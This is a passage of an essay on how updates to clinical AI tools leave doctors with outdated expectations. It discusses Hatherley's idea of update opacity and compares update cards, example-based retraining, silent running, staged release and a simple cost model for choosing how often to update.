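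Suppose the old readmission tool would have rated an 82-year-old man as high risk, and the new one rates him as low risk, listing his short stay and stable kidney function as the reasons. The old version might have listed the same two factors but weighted them differently. The doctor learns which factors the new version used but can't tell whether the developer corrected a mistake or introduced one.

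Most explanations of complex models are approximations, and Hatherley cites research in which some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. If evidence shows that the new version is more reliable overall, it may still be worse for patients like the one being treated.

Simple models are an exception. Suppose a tool adds up points, with a weight *w* for each feature *x*. Then the change in a patient's score is:

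new score − old score = sum over all features of (new *w* − old *w*) × *x*

If a score used to add 4 points for being over 75 and 2 for a previous admission, and now adds 1 and 3, a patient over 75 with one previous admission drops from 6 points to 4. The doctor can see that the points for age fell by three and the points for the admission rose by one. This comparison shows exactly why the score changed, but not whether the new weights are better.

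Hatherley therefore suggests that simpler models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions, even if they are less accurate, because clinicians and the model together might still make better decisions. He treats this as a question for experiments. The second version of Epic's sepsis model was more complex than the first and much better at ranking patients. A hospital would need strong evidence that clinicians make better decisions with a simpler model before giving up a gain of that size.

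To decide when to check the tool, the readmission doctor needs to know where it makes errors. A developer can tell her that without being able to explain any single prediction. Knowing why an answer changed would help more when she has to choose between two answers for one patient, or when she meets a kind of patient nobody tested the tool on. So a good notice could correct most of an outdated mental model while barely reducing update opacity in Hatherley's sense.

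### Whether the demand is a double standard

One might object that it is unfair to demand more openness about changes from software than from the medical profession. Doctors change their minds, often without telling colleagues, and professional bodies revise guidelines whose reasoning many readers never see.

Hatherley replies that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which confused doctors and made them distrustful. He also gives several reasons to worry more about AI. A colleague can answer questions about why her advice changed. Human experts are also less likely than AI to change their answers drastically when what they know changes slightly. Users of automated tools tend to accept the output without looking further, and one model can affect far more decisions than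 one doctor.

This reply works well against the comparison with a colleague, though people's accounts of their own reasoning can also be rationalisations. It works less well against the comparison with guidelines, because a guideline can't answer questions and can affect as many patients as any AI tool. The better reply is that a reader can compare the old and new guidelines and see which instruction changed, while a doctor would learn nothing from reading the millions of weights in two neural networks.

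This objection also leaves out an advantage of software. A developer can run last year's model on today's patient record, whereas nobody can get the second opinion a colleague would have given last year. Because AI developers can measure the change at modest cost, it is reasonable to ask more of them in this respect.

### Notices and update cards

The easiest way to pass on that information is in writing. Release notes usually list new functions and fixes. Hatherley proposes a fuller document called an update card, which would report new performance figures, changes in the training data, new biases and limitations, and changes to the error boundary. But he doubts it would help much, because a card describes the model in general rather than its reasoning, it gives clinicians more to read, and a developer that updates a tool every other day could not keep up with the cards.

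Researchers do not appear to have tested update cards on clinicians. In the picture-labelling experiment, an update notice raised people's trust in an AI that was no more accurate than at the start, so a notice that leads with improved accuracy could do harm. Here is how one for the readmission tool might look, with invented details:

> *Illustration only*
>
> **Readmission tool: version 2 starts on Monday 1 March**
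>
> Check every prediction for patients aged 75 or over. In tests on past patients, version 2 was wrong for 20 of 200 people in this group. Version 1 was right for all of them. Please don't rely on your experience with version 1 here.
>
> The usual error is a low-risk rating for someone who needs support after discharge.
>
> For patients under 75, version 2 made no errors in 800 cases, compared with 50 for version 1. Keep checking these patients until we review the first three months.
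>
> The alert threshold is the same. We have changed page 2 of the discharge protocol and slide 9 of the induction course. Please discard old copies.
>
> See five patients on whom the versions disagree: [link]
>
> Questions or suspected errors: [name and extension]

The notice starts with what the doctor should do differently and leaves out the rise in overall accuracy. The request to disregard old experience could matter as much as the figures, because a doctor who discounts what she learned from version 1 should relearn much faster. It is unknown whether a sentence in a notice can make her do that.

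It also includes a request that she keep checking younger patients for now. Finding no errors in 800 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of about one in 270, and the tool may behave differently on live data. The drawback is three months of checks that may find nothing.

Whoever writes this notice needs test results split by age. If the developer reports only overall accuracy, the hospital has to run the comparison itself or ask the developer for the results of each case.

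### Examples, retraining and comparing explanations

Clinicians may learn more from seeing patients on whom the old and new versions disagree than from a table of figures. In the grid experiment, people were much better at recognising a harmful update when they saw both agents in the situations where their scores differed most. Such cases are also easy to find. In the readmission example, the two versions disagree on 70 of 1,000 patients: 50 whom only the old version gets wrong and 20 whom only the new one does.

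Showing a doctor only disagreements could make her trust the new version too little. Every elderly patient in the set would be one the new version got wrong, so she might conclude that it is useless for that group, even though it is right for 180 of 200. The examples therefore need the error rate beside them, as in the sample notice.

A hospital could build these cases into a short retraining session. The Dutch tutorial with three scans considerably raised physicians' knowledge of a tool, but it was their first introduction to it. Physicians with a year's experience might find it harder to replace what they already know. A test of retraining after an update would have to include experienced users and measure their decisions as well as their quiz answers. A 15-minute session for each of 200 doctors would also take 50 hours of clinical time, or 600 hours a year with monthly updates.

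A more ambitious idea is to give clinicians an explanation that compares the versions, which Hatherley calls bi-factual. It could show, for example, why the current version rated a patient as low risk when the previous one rated a similar patient as high risk. Researchers have developed many methods for counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to differ to produce another output, but have paid little attention to bi-factual ones.

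Such an explanation would address update opacity directly, but it would probably be another approximation. If it works by comparing separate explanations of the two models, an error in either explanation could look like a change of reasoning. Clinicians would also have more to read for each patient. The mushroom and loan experiments didn't test this kind of explanation, since participants saw only the current model's explanations. For now, comparing explanations is a research idea, and a list of patients whose predictions changed would be more useful to a hospital.

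### Trying the new version first

A hospital can also delay releasing the new version to clinicians so that it can study it first. In silent running, the new version scores current patients in the background while staff still see the old version's scores. Mass General Brigham tested Epic's second sepsis model this way. Other health systems kept the first version running silently after they had switched to the second, which also allows a comparison, but too late to warn clinicians before the switch.

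Testing on stored records is faster than silent running, so silent running is most useful for problems that appear only in live data, such as a missing laboratory feed. Neither method shows how clinicians will respond.

Both can also hide new errors when clinicians act on the old version's advice. Suppose the old version correctly rates the 20 elderly patients in the example as high risk, and the new one rates them as low risk. During the silent run, the doctor sees the old rating and enrols all 20 in the support programme. If the programme keeps half of them out of hospital, the new version's ratings will appear correct for those 10, and only 10 of its 20 new errors will show up in the records.

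Clinicians could reduce this problem by reviewing the patients on whom the versions disagree, without knowing which version gave which answer. They would have to judge who would have returned without support, which is difficult, but they would have only 70 records to read.

With a staged release, some wards start using the new version before others. This limits the number of patients at risk and lets the hospital measure team performance. But if errors in the team's decisions rose from 2% to 4%, the hospital would need about 1,140 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two wards that each discharge 100 patients a week would take more than 11 weeks to reach that number, and longer if the wards differ in other ways. During that time, doctors who work on both wards have to remember which version they are using.

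The hospital could get an earlier signal from what clinicians do. Delegates at the MHRA workshop suggested watching for shorter review times and less feedback as possible signs that clinicians are checking less carefully. A hospital could apply the same idea to an update by recording for which patients clinicians check or override the tool's output. If the errors have moved to elderly patients but clinicians are still checking only younger ones, they probably still hold the old belief. This would take days rather than months, without waiting for outcomes.

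If a new version performs poorly, the hospital may want to return to the old one. The delegates wanted change control plans to define when this would happen and how users would be told. For clinicians, the return is another update and needs its own notice, because anyone who has just learned to check elderly patients would now be checking the wrong group. The staged pathways that the UK government has promised to explore have a different purpose, which is to give earlier access to promising tools under close supervision.

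Changing the threshold can preserve some of what users know. After the tuberculosis updates, a new threshold could restore the old sensitivity. A developer could also convert all the new scores to the old scale, so that a score of 60 still meant roughly the same risk. But the Norwegian mammography study showed that a score can keep its general meaning and still go to different patients. The tests of new thresholds described earlier used stored images and records, so they measured how many alerts users would get but not how users would respond.

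### How often to update

Delaying an update leaves patients with a version that somebody already knows is worse. In the glucose study, for example, the unchanged model did worse than the one retrained on all past data. But each update gives clinicians something to relearn, and they may stop reading notices that arrive every few weeks.

A rough model shows how the two costs compare. Suppose a hospital uses a tool for *n* thousand patients a month. Each month of development would prevent a further *g* errors per 1,000 patients, and each release causes *K* extra errors in total while clinicians relearn the tool. If the hospital updates every *T* months, the extra errors per month are:

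*K* ÷ *T* + *g* × *n* × *T* ÷ 2

The first part is the burden of relearning, and the second is the burden of waiting. Their total is lowest when *T* equals the square root of 2*K* ÷ (*g* × *n*). The table sets both *g* and *n* to an invented value of one, and compares a disruptive update (*K* = 18) with one that a good notice and short retraining have made easier (*K* = 2).

| Time between updates | Extra errors a year from waiting | Total with *K* = 18 | Total with *K* = 2 |
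|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 222 | 30 |
| 2 months | 12 | 120 | 24 |
| 6 months | 36 | 72 | 40 |
| 12 months | 72 | 90 | 74 |

With disruptive updates, the hospital does best to wait six months between updates. With the easier ones, it can update every two months and have a third as many extra errors. Better communication therefore makes each update less disruptive and lets patients benefit from improvements sooner. Training a model to avoid new errors could also lower *K*, though the model would lose some accuracy.

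In this model, the case for bundling several changes into one release assumes that a big update is no harder to relearn than a small one. This is plausible if most of the effort goes into noticing the update and reading about it. If *K* instead grows in proportion to the number of changes, waiting to bundle them saves no effort. Nobody seems to have measured which is closer to the truth in hospitals, and bundling could be worse than separate releases if the notice is too long for anyone to finish.

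Delegates at the MHRA workshop asked for guidance on which changes should automatically trigger a message to users, especially changes to outputs, thresholds, interpretation or workflow. Developers could report other changes more passively, such as in a log that users can look up. They could sensibly send a message whenever any clinician should now do something differently. A faster server would then go in the log, while the readmission update would get a message, even though the tool had improved and its threshold was the same.

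Developers could release routine improvements on fixed dates that staff can plan for, and release repairs to dangerous faults immediately, each with its own notice. Each notice should compare the new version with the one clinicians last used, even if the developer has built several others since.

A hospital that postpones an update also needs to set a date for deciding whether to install it. Many organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model three years after the second came out. Some may have had good reasons, such as the work of choosing a new threshold. But clinicians at these organisations kept a familiar tool with weaker predictions, and the patients affected by those predictions probably had no say in the decision.
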